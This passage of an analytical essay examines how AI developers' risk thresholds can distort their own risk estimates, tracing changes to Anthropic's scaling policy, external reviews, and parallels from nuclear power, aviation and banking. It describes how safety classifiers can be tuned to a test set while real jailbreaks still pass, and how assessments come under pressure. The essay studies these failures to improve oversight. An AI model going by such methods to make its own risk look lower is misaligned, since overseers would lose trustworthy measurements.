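Outsiders can also use the method, though less accurately. Using a public collection of older chatbot conversations instead of OpenAI's private data raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. An independent evaluator without access to the company's records could therefore publish forecasts for others to check.

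OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so the method can't provide a bias factor for the rarest harms. A developer could assume that its estimates for those harms are as biased as its estimates for common misbehaviour, but the errors may have different causes. For example, a mismatch in web browsing is little evidence of whether experts have misjudged a terrorist's skill. For rare harms, the measured errors are more useful as a warning of how wrong a careful forecast can be. If an estimate might be 21 times too low, it has to be below about 1 in 21,000 before the developer can be confident of meeting a line of 1 in 1,000.

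## Checking whether the threshold distorts the measurement

Most of the errors described in the last section could occur even if nobody cared what the estimate was. But the people who estimate a system's risk usually work for the company that wants to release it, and a high estimate can cost that company a lot. A threshold meant to limit risk may therefore give the developer a reason to underestimate it.

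### Why a costly threshold discourages candour

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Declaring it costs the company K, because it must then add safeguards or pause. If it declares nothing and the model has in fact crossed, the company loses W through accidents, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. If it puts the chance of a crossing at q, keeping quiet has an expected cost of qW, so the company does better to declare a crossing only when

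q > K/W

Let W be 50. If declaring a crossing means adding safeguards that cost 1, the company declares one whenever it thinks the chance of a crossing is above 2%. If it means a long pause that costs 40, the company waits until it thinks the chance is above 80%.

A company can reasonably want stronger evidence before pausing than before adding a filter, but outsiders hear only its declaration, not q. If declaring a crossing would trigger only the cheap safeguards and the company declares nothing, outsiders can infer that it puts the chance of a crossing at 2% or less. If a declaration would trigger the pause, the company's estimate could be anything up to 80%. Few companies would want to admit to a 70% chance and carry on, so their staff also have a reason to argue for a lower estimate. And W includes only the company's own losses. The public would lose far more in a catastrophe, so the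 company's cutoff may be too high for the public even if its estimates are honest.

### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Anthropic was able to put the ASL-3 protections in place, and did so while still unsure that Claude Opus 4 needed them. Crossing the next thresholds in its policy would have been much more burdensome. These included CBRN-4, which concerned substantial help to a state's weapons programme, and AI R&D-5, which concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI development.

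In February 2026 Karnofsky said that people at Anthropic generally took the policy to mean the company would have to protect a model's weights from state-backed thieves once the model crossed either of these thresholds. He said the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much.

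Staff therefore knew that declaring a crossing could be extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky thought it would do the public little discernible good. He writes that the risk assessment felt subject to "distortive pressure". There seemed to him to be enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wished it weren't there.

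Karnofsky's account is good evidence that there was pressure, but it gives no evidence that the pressure led to a false result. He doesn't report that anyone changed a score or dropped a test. He led the rewrite of the policy, so he has a reason to stress the old one's faults, although the admission is awkward for his employer. His assurance that the calls were reasonable is weaker evidence than his report of the pressure, because people often don't notice when pressure has shifted their judgement.

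The pressure from the same policy also did some good. Karnofsky credits the policy with making researchers prioritise jailbreak-resistant classifiers and getting many busy departments to cooperate on them. He concludes that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. In the formula above, an achievable target keeps K small, so staff can admit that they need to meet it.

### Where the pressure can act

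Pressure can shift many small judgements without anyone lying. Suppose a risk estimate is the product of five inputs, such as the number of attackers and the share who get past the safeguards, and experts disagree about each one. If the assessors set each input 20% below their best guess, the estimate falls to 0.8⁵, or about a third, of what their best guesses would give. Each choice would look defensible to a reviewer who examined it separately.

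A threshold can more easily distort the measurement when tests stop giving clear answers. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by then, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart, so Anthropic has to rely more on judgement.

A developer can also choose its tests. Anthropic's first policy specified evaluations in advance, and its board had to approve them. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped this approach in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often, and because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious. Those are good reasons, but a team that picks its tests as it goes can discard an alarming test as flawed and keep a reassuring one with similar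 flaws. A company could keep most of the flexibility by recording its tests and the scores that would count as crossing the threshold before it sees any results, then publishing a reason for each later change.

A developer can also move the threshold, which is more visible than distorting the measurement. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out a crossing with confidence. Two weeks later the company removed that threshold. According to GovAI, the new policy kept only a more distant one, for AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, which it no longer promises to do.

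A company that finds that it can't measure its threshold has an honest reason to replace it, even though the timing looks convenient. Anthropic had already started publishing sabotage risk reports for its strongest models instead of relying only on its judgement that they were below the threshold.

Anthropic has since adjusted the new threshold as well. In April it clarified that progress in AI capabilities had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it addressed the case where AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress slow down. Suppose progress used to run at 1 unit a year and would now run at 0.6 without AI, but AI doubles it to 1.2. The threshold is not met, because 1.2 is well short of double the old pace. Anthropic argues that AI may only be making up for a slowdown in this case, while the threshold is meant to mark the start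 of runaway self-improvement. This argument is fair, but both times Anthropic chose the interpretation that makes the threshold harder to meet.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, any leading developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would still prefer them to honour a threshold when they think a crossing shouldn't count.

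Finally, a developer can train a system to do better on the test without making it much safer. Suppose a classifier lets through 2% of attacks, both in a well-known test set and in real use. Engineers train it on attacks like those in the test until it lets through only 0.1% of them, but it still lets through 1.8% of real attacks. The measured risk has fallen by 95% and the actual risk by only 10%, so the estimate is now too low by a factor of 18. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a team with a target score will work on whatever raises the score. Karnofsky warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and neglect its purpose. Testing the classifier on a second set of attacks that the engineers never see would reveal the gap.

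### The policy change of February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up with its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this requirement. The earlier versions already allowed exceptions in a footnote, which GovAI points out let Anthropic loosen its safeguards in some circumstances. From 2024, these included a competitor approaching the same threshold without equivalent protection.

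Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky's separate argument about distorted assessments would apply even to a company with no competitors.

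Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of the old promise. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, each report must cover all publicly released models and the riskier models used internally. It gives the evidence and reasoning for the company's decisions to go ahead. Anthropic commits to admitting when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so many people could object to a misleading public version.

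If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, as well as from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past the automated research threshold. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. These promises could move the distortion to judgements about competitors. A company that wants to avoid a delay now has a reason to conclude that its competitors are close behind and that at least one is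 careless, and outsiders would find those judgements even harder to check than a capability test.

### Candour without an automatic hold

Separating the estimate from its consequences should make assessors more honest, but then a high estimate no longer blocks deployment automatically. Suppose that under an automatic rule, pressure leads assessors to clear 30% of the systems that are really over the line, and the company holds back the other 70%. Without the rule, the assessors identify all of these systems, and the company decides whether to deploy each one. If it holds back half of them, the share of dangerous systems that reach the public rises from 30% to 50%. Removing the rule reduces danger only if the company voluntarily holds back more than 70%.

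If the old pressure led assessors to clear 80% of dangerous systems, the company would need to hold back only 20% of them to match the old rule. Candid reports also let customers, regulators and other developers respond to dangers, a benefit this comparison leaves out.

In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reached a mixed verdict. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because they thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and they doubted that a report admitting a high risk while defending the release would have the same effect. They worried less than other critics about losing the pause because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

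On balance they preferred an honest account of Anthropic's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep, and they thought the Risk Reports added significant value. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness. Their judgement depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy, since the company still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded the last point, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

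### Declaring the automated research threshold

The new policy had its first serious trial in autumn 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces it through the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In its August Risk Report, the company had put the acceleration in its AI progress at "less than a factor of 2", the threshold. On 2 November it told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold, and that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. On 9 November it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

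The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's progress across models. But the August wording shows how a true statement can mislead. METR had seen the private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, disagreed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concluded from the published version of the report that Anthropic had probably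 already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic declared the crossing before its models had clearly demonstrated it. We would expect this from Karnofsky's argument once a declaration no longer forces a pause. But this is only one case, and the company had other reasons to be candid. It made the declaration in a prospectus, where misleading investors can bring legal penalties, and five days after an outside reviewer had said publicly that the crossing might already have happened.

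On 30 November, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic did this even though it had dropped its general promise to pause. But version 3.4 requires a delay at this threshold only in the two situations that depend on competitors, and Anthropic can end a voluntary pause at any time.

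### Letting someone else check the estimate

An outside assessor doesn't bear the losses from a delay, so K is close to zero for the person making the judgement. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since the November declaration was based partly on future models, it is unclear whether any current model triggers this rule. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and Anthropic has arranged several that were not required.

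When the policy requires a review, the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation should not depend entirely on companies like it for income. They see almost everything and may publish what they like, except confidential information. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profit groups best qualified to do the work, which makes suitable reviewers harder to find.

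The voluntary reviews have had looser terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. A veto can still mislead readers if a company uses it selectively. If four of ten reviews are critical and the company blocks two of those, readers see two critical reviews out of eight, or 25% instead of 40%.

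METR had much better access for its wider study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust, though, and METR itself found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

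An outside reviewer who could read the private report has already corrected one point in the public record, which would otherwise have shown only that the acceleration was below 2. A reviewer who works from a company's own report may still miss what the company never wrote down. Evaluators placed inside the company could look for it, and in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has begun working with such evaluators. He had earlier proposed giving them access similar to an employee's.

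### Letting someone else set the line

Review improves the estimate but leaves the release decision with the developer. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that government should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Independent assessors could then estimate the risk while a public authority sets the maximum allowed.

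Such a rule would also reduce what a developer loses by answering honestly. Suppose that half of the 40 units a company loses by pausing come from falling behind competitors. If the rule makes those competitors stop at the same level of risk, K falls to 20, and the company's cutoff for admitting a crossing drops from 80% to 40%. That is still high, so a developer would have some reason to withhold bad news from the assessors, who depend on the developer for much of their evidence. The authority may instead lean toward blocking models, because the public will blame it for a disaster it allowed but will rarely notice the benefits lost when it wrongly blocks a model.

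A limit on the risk of each release also leaves companies free to race. If every release carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, a developer that makes ten releases a year runs a yearly risk of about 1%, even though each release passes its audit. The first company to pass may win the most customers, so each has a reason to hurry its assessors and to start on the next model while it waits for the audit. An audit before release also does nothing to reduce the risk from a model the company already uses internally to build its successor.

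Amodei's outline for legislation therefore lists speed limits separately from testing and auditing. Anthropic had made a similar point in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a roadmap in which Anthropic suggests that a measure on the pace of development may be needed in addition to rules against releasing dangerous models.

As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks the company should stop altogether.

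Two weeks is little time for the kinds of test that have found the most. In the laboratory trial with novices, the experiment alone took eight weeks. But a fixed wait has an advantage over a danger threshold because a lower risk estimate doesn't shorten it. To avoid the wait, the company would have to argue that its new model doesn't advance the frontier, which would be awkward to tell customers.

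## Comparing with nuclear power, aviation and banking

AI developers publish too little about their acceptable-risk lines for anyone to check most of this reasoning against their records. Nuclear power, aviation and banking have numerical limits, and official documents describe what operators did after changing how they measured a risk.

### Nuclear power: a better meter and a higher output

Every US reactor's licence caps its thermal power, or how much heat it may produce. From 1974, federal rules also required most operators to show that their emergency cooling would cope with a major leak even if the reactor had been running at 102% of its cap. Travers (2000) proposed changing this requirement in *Revision of Part 50, Appendix K, “ECCS Evaluation Models”*, a paper submitted to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The paper reports that the NRC searched the records of the 1974 decision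 and found no stated reason for choosing 2%. The NRC concluded that the margin was there to cover errors in measuring the reactor's power.

Operators calculate that power from a heat balance, which depends on the flow of feedwater, the water that the reactor's heat turns into steam. They traditionally measured the flow with a venturi, a narrow section of pipe that creates a pressure difference. Newer ultrasonic meters send sound through the water instead, and their makers promised smaller errors. In 2000 the NRC therefore allowed operators to assume less than 102% if they could justify a smaller measurement error. A notice from the NRC (2007) gives an example in which an operator cuts the error to 0.5% and raises its licensed power by 1.5%.

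This is the proof-of-safety rule from the section on release rules. With the old meter, a reactor set to run at 100% power might actually run anywhere from 98% to 102%. With the new one, operators can aim for 101.5% and be confident that the reactor is running between 101% and 102%. The top of the range is the same, but typical power is 1.5% higher.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, argued that plants would be safer overall because they would be less likely to exceed the power that the safety analysis covered. The NRC did not accept this for plants that used the new rule to raise their output. It thought their overall margin of safety might shrink, probably only slightly. It allowed the change because 1% more power would make the fuel's metal casing only about 15°F hotter in an accident, while other cautious assumptions in the analysis added hundreds of degrees to the calculated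 temperature.

The NRC had also asked for comments on what should happen if a plant's measurement error exceeded the 2% allowance. The institute suggested that operators could offset the excess with the margin in other cautious assumptions. The NRC rejected this and said that operators should correct the problem, for example by running at lower power in the meantime. A plant's output could therefore rise or fall depending on how accurate its measurements were.

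### Byron and Braidwood

By March 2004, 30 US reactors used an ultrasonic meter called Crossflow, according to the NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004*. Thirteen of them had used it to raise their licensed power. The other 17, including the four reactors at Byron and Braidwood in Illinois, used it only to recover output they thought they were losing. Deposits can build up in a venturi flow meter and make the flow look higher than it is, so operators unknowingly run the reactor below its licensed power. The plants corrected their venturi readings with a factor from the ultrasonic meter. The NRC had approved the meter for raising licensed power but had not specifically reviewed its use for recovering output, which didn't require NRC permission.

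At Byron, the ultrasonic meters read too low, which made the calculated power too low. When operators raised the calculated power to the cap, the actual power exceeded it. *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded* (Kuczynski, 2004), the plant's report to the NRC, puts the worst case at 102.62% of licensed power for one reactor and 101.88% for the other, possibly since May 2000. The first reactor's excess was larger than the 2% that the NRC usually allowed for measurement error. Engineers then checked the flow with a radioactive tracer and found that the old venturis had been accurate and the correction had introduced the error.

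Byron's owner, Exelon, had plenty of warning. Its slides for a meeting with the NRC, attached to Hills's (2003) letter, *Public Meeting to Discuss Operation Above the Licensed Thermal Power Limits*, show that Byron and Braidwood produced different amounts of electricity as soon as the meters were in use. Several reviews between 1999 and 2002 examined why. One in February 2002 found that the reactors' fuel use looked odd, and Byron stopped using the correction. The plant resumed using it after the company's fuel specialists decided the figures were within the expected range. A review in October 2002 could not explain the difference in output but concluded that Byron was within its limit, although Exelon acknowledged that the person who did the evaluation disagreed.

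An NRC inspector based at the plant listed the question as unresolved, and the NRC wrote to the company about it. Exelon replied that the reactor was within its limit, but it began a new series of tests in March 2003. That August, engineers compared the meters on Byron's four feedwater pipes with the meter on the pipe that supplied them all. The readings differed by 1.57%, more than twice the permitted 0.70%, and the plant reduced power. Hills wrote that the NRC's involvement had been necessary to resolve the problem in good time.

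Exelon's first estimate of the error was also too low. In September 2003 it estimated that the two Byron reactors had reached at most 101.6% and 100.4%, and that one at Braidwood had reached 100.3%. For Byron, it had assumed the ultrasonic meter on the shared pipe was right. The tracer showed that this meter was biased too, and the estimated excess at the second reactor rose from 0.4% to 1.88%. The tracer could reveal an error that both ultrasonic meters made because it worked differently.

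The NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007), an internal staff note, counts six plants that had exceeded their licensed power because of Crossflow. It also says that the NRC's own evaluations in 2000 had not dealt adequately with how water flows through the pipes. In September 2007 the NRC suspended its approval of the meter for new uses. One of its main objections was that the maker had assumed a laboratory calibration would hold in a power plant. In January 2004 the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska had won permission to raise its power, but it gave the permission back in May without having used it, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

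These events put the public in little danger. The NRC rated Byron's violation as having very low safety significance because the accident analyses had large margins. Byron and Braidwood later applied to raise their licensed power by 1.63% using another company's ultrasonic meter, and the NRC approved the increase.

### A risk study that led to stricter rules

Better measurement has also made nuclear rules stricter. In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full attempt to calculate the probability of a serious reactor accident. It showed that a large part of the risk could come from a station blackout, in which a plant loses both its outside electricity supply and its backup generators. Most plants need this power to run the pumps that cool the reactor after it shuts down. Later experience suggested that both sources were less reliable than engineers had thought. In 1988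 the NRC required every plant to be able to withstand a blackout for a set period and recover from it.

The study raised the estimate of one danger at plants that were already running, but any safety gain came from the mitigation the regulator then required. Similarly, the test in the yes-or-no example reduced risk when the default was to release. By contrast, the ultrasonic meters increased risk because the margin was limiting operators, and a smaller measurement error let them use part of it.

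The stricter rule, on blackouts, came 13 years after the study. The NRC proposed the looser rule, on power margins, in October 1999 and had the final version ready by the following March. The blackout rule was a much bigger change, so it would have taken longer anyway. But it also cost operators money, while the looser rule earned them some. All six organisations that commented on the looser rule supported it: four electricity companies, the industry body and a maker of ultrasonic meters.

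### Aviation: from 2,000 feet to 1,000

Air traffic controllers used to keep aircraft at cruising height at least 2,000 feet apart vertically, partly because altimeters are less accurate in thin air. Better altimeters and autopilots let them halve this distance, starting over the North Atlantic in March 1997. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum in Domestic United States Airspace* (2003) extended the change to US airspace from January 2005, adding six flight levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet to the seven already in use. The agency wanted to save fuel and time and to fit in more traffic. Aircraft without the required equipment mostly had to stay out of this altitude range, and controllers kept any exceptions 2,000 feet above or below other traffic.

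An altimeter is both a measuring instrument and a mitigation. A more accurate one keeps the aircraft closer to its assigned height, which makes a collision less likely at any given spacing. The authorities offset part of that gain by moving aircraft closer together, up to a stated risk limit. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, sets this limit at 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from the loss of vertical separation. ICAO allows at most 2.5 of these for technical risk, which comes from errors in holding height. The rest is for operational risk, which comes from mistakes by pilots and controllers and from emergencies.

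Nobody could confirm such a low rate by counting accidents. In 2003 the FAA noted that aircraft had flown about 19 million hours safely with the smaller spacing. By the rule of three, that many hours without a fatal collision show only that the rate is below about 160 per billion hours, more than 30 times the target. Supporting the target would take 600 million hours without one. Monitoring agencies therefore estimate the risk from things that happen more often. They measure how well aircraft hold their height, sample traffic each December and collect reports of large height deviations, in which an aircraft is at a level where controllers don't expect it.

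The table shows the results for 2025 from ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026), in fatal accidents per billion flight hours.

| Area | Technical risk | Operational risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 2.5 | None of its own | 5 |
| Pacific | 0.22 | 5.45 | 5.67 |
| Asia | 0.84 | 0.71 | 1.55 |

The altimeters work as their designers promised. Technical risk over the Pacific is less than a tenth of its limit, but human error puts total risk over its limit. Total risk was also over the limit in 2024, according to PARMO, one of the two agencies that monitor the area. In Indonesian airspace in 2025, technical risk was likewise within its limit but total risk was not. In the Middle East, both were well below their limits, according to MIDRMA's *RVSM Safety Monitoring Report (SMR) 2025* (2026).

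The most common mistake happens when one control centre hands a flight over to the next and gets the height or time wrong, or forgets to pass the details on. Such errors made up 70 of the 147 height deviations that agencies recorded in the Pacific area in 2025, and 458 of the 813 in Asia. Malaysia's aviation regulator, CAAM, warned airlines about them in July 2025 in *Elevated Risk of Mid-Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace*. Under the old 2,000-foot spacing, an aircraft 1,000 feet from its proper level would usually have been in an empty layer of sky, but other aircraft may now be using that layer. The old spacing allowed for inaccurate altimeters, but it also gave some protection against coordination errors, which better altimeters don't prevent.

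Where the estimated risk is over the limit, the authorities use the estimate to find and fix the worst places, and have not gone back to 2,000 feet of vertical separation. On the boundary between the Mumbai and Muscat control areas, for example, controllers reported 138 height deviations in 2023 and 52 in 2025, after India improved its coverage with satellite tracking. The estimated risk there fell from 2.79 to 0.04 per billion hours. Exceeding this limit leads to repairs but doesn't stop flights, so the limit is much weaker than a line that forbids a release.

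The estimates also depend on people reporting mistakes, including their own. Mongolia recorded two deviations of any kind in 2025, or one for every 64,000 hours of flying, while Asia as a whole recorded a height deviation about every 14,000 hours. Mongolia's controllers may be unusually careful, or they may report less. ICAO publishes the reporting rates alongside the risk estimates, so readers can at least see where a low estimate might result from underreporting.

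A further reduction in vertical spacing is already under study. *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry* (Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues, 2025) calculates that altimeters based on satellite navigation could in theory allow a spacing of 500 feet and still meet the safety target by a small margin. The calculation covers only the technical risk. The paper also lists obstacles such as the jamming of satellite signals and the collision warning systems that aircraft carry.

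### Banking: a new model at JPMorgan

Banks commonly limit a trading desk's *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of how much the desk could lose on a bad day. A one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level means losses should exceed $100 million on only 1 trading day in 20. If the desk is at its limit, it has to cut its positions, get the limit raised or find that its VaR is lower than it thought.

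In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out, exceeded its limit on value at risk (VaR), an estimate of potential losses. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports that the bank temporarily raised the limit, and the office then won approval for a new VaR model that roughly halved the measured risk. Nobody lowered the limit to match, so the office could hold about twice as much under the same limit, and it used the new model to take on more risk. Its positions in credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts, lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

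Much of the fall in measured risk came from a mistake. The bank's task force reported in January 2013 that staff ran the model through spreadsheets and copied data into them by hand. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate goes from 100 to 110, the result should be 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gives 10/210, or 4.8%. The error made prices look about half as volatile as they were. In the terms used in the section on estimates that are too low, the bias factor is about 2 for any part of the portfolio the error affected.

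Daily results should have exposed an error of this size quickly. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and the VaR is half what it should be, losses will exceed it on about 1 day in 5 instead of 1 in 20. Over three months of trading, that is about 12 days instead of 3. But frequent feedback is much less useful when the people it would embarrass can adjust it, and the office's traders had a say in how to value their own positions. According to The Hill's *Senate report rips JPMorgan for skirting rules, disguising losses*, the Senate investigators found a bank spreadsheet from March 2012 that put the year's losses at $161 million, while the office's previous valuation method would have put them at $593 million.

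The bank had other warnings. ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors* recounts that in February a different measure of risk showed the trades could lose $6.3 billion, close to the final figure, and that a senior risk manager called it "garbage". By 17 April, the office had been over another of its limits for 71 days and was exceeding it by 1,074%, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate report. The bank withdrew the new VaR model in May. In July the JPMorgan Chase *CIO Task Force Update* described the office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems early that year as poor.

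Several of the office's limits evidently didn't constrain it. It ignored one for 71 days, so it might have built up its positions even if the old VaR model had stayed in place. The new model certainly removed an obstacle, but nobody can tell how much of the $6.2 billion loss it caused.

The subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate whenever a bank adopts a model that substantially lowers its measured risk. Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* reports that an official from the bank's regulator agreed at the Senate hearing that the new way of measuring should have been a "red flag". Investors had even less chance to notice, because the bank didn't tell them it had changed the model.

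### How far the comparison reaches AI

The recommendation on new models would suit AI developers too. If a developer's estimated risk falls by half, a reviewer should ask whether the system became safer or the method changed, and should be especially careful with a new method that appears just when the developer needs a lower estimate to stay below its line. Developers could make this easier by estimating the risk with both the old and the new method for one release. A better method may well show that the old one was too cautious, so a sudden fall in the estimate doesn't prove an error. But Byron and JPMorgan both acted on favourable new readings before checking them by independent means.

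Crossflow's failure outside the laboratory also has a close parallel in AI. OpenAI's forecast for "calculator hacking" was 21 times too low, mainly because its simulation differed from the real service. At Byron, the actual power was only 1.03 times the estimate. The nuclear engineers were measuring the flow of water through a pipe, with physics they understood, and could compare similar reactors at two plants, but they still took more than three years to find the error. An AI developer estimating how often its model would help someone build a biological weapon has no equivalent of the tracer test to show whether its estimate is right.

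The numerical limits matter too. Byron's licence stated its maximum power, so once the tracer results came back, nobody could dispute that the plant had exceeded its limit, and it had to notify the NRC. If an AI developer describes its risk as "low" and later concludes that the risk was several times higher than it had believed, outsiders can't tell whether the developer crossed its line, and the developer may not know either.

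Outside regulators did much of the checking in these cases. The NRC had to approve each increase in licensed power, and its inspector kept the question about Byron open after the company had answered it. AI developers mostly approve their own methods, although the evaluators that Anthropic has begun to place inside the company could eventually play a role like the inspector's. Regulators also make mistakes. The NRC approved Crossflow on the basis of an inadequate evaluation, and JPMorgan's regulator received reports of hundreds of breaches while it was paying more attention to other parts of the bank.

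Aircraft collisions are too rare for aviation safety monitors to estimate the risk by counting them, so they combine hundreds of minor deviations a year with a model of how a deviation becomes a collision. AI companies could similarly collect near misses, such as jailbreaks that worked but led to no harm. Modelling how these near misses could lead to a disaster would be the hard part. Two aircraft at the same height collide if their paths cross at the same moment, and monitors can use traffic data to estimate how often that is likely to happen. Whether a jailbreak leads to a disaster depends on what the attacker knows and wants.

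Mistakes are also easier to undo in these industries. Byron cut its power as soon as the August test failed, and controllers can leave more space around any aircraft. An AI developer can add restrictions to a model in the same way only while it keeps the model on its own servers. It will also have a new model to measure within months, while Byron's reactors stayed much the same from year to year.

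These cases can't show how often better measurement leads to looser operation. They illustrate particular mechanisms and are not a random sample, and a meter that changed nothing would leave little trace in the records. Even the 13 reactors out of 30 that used Crossflow to raise their licensed power don't provide a rate, because plants bought the meter to produce more. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to list every important change in measurement that a regulator dealt with over, say, twenty years, and count how many led to looser operation, stricter operation or neither.
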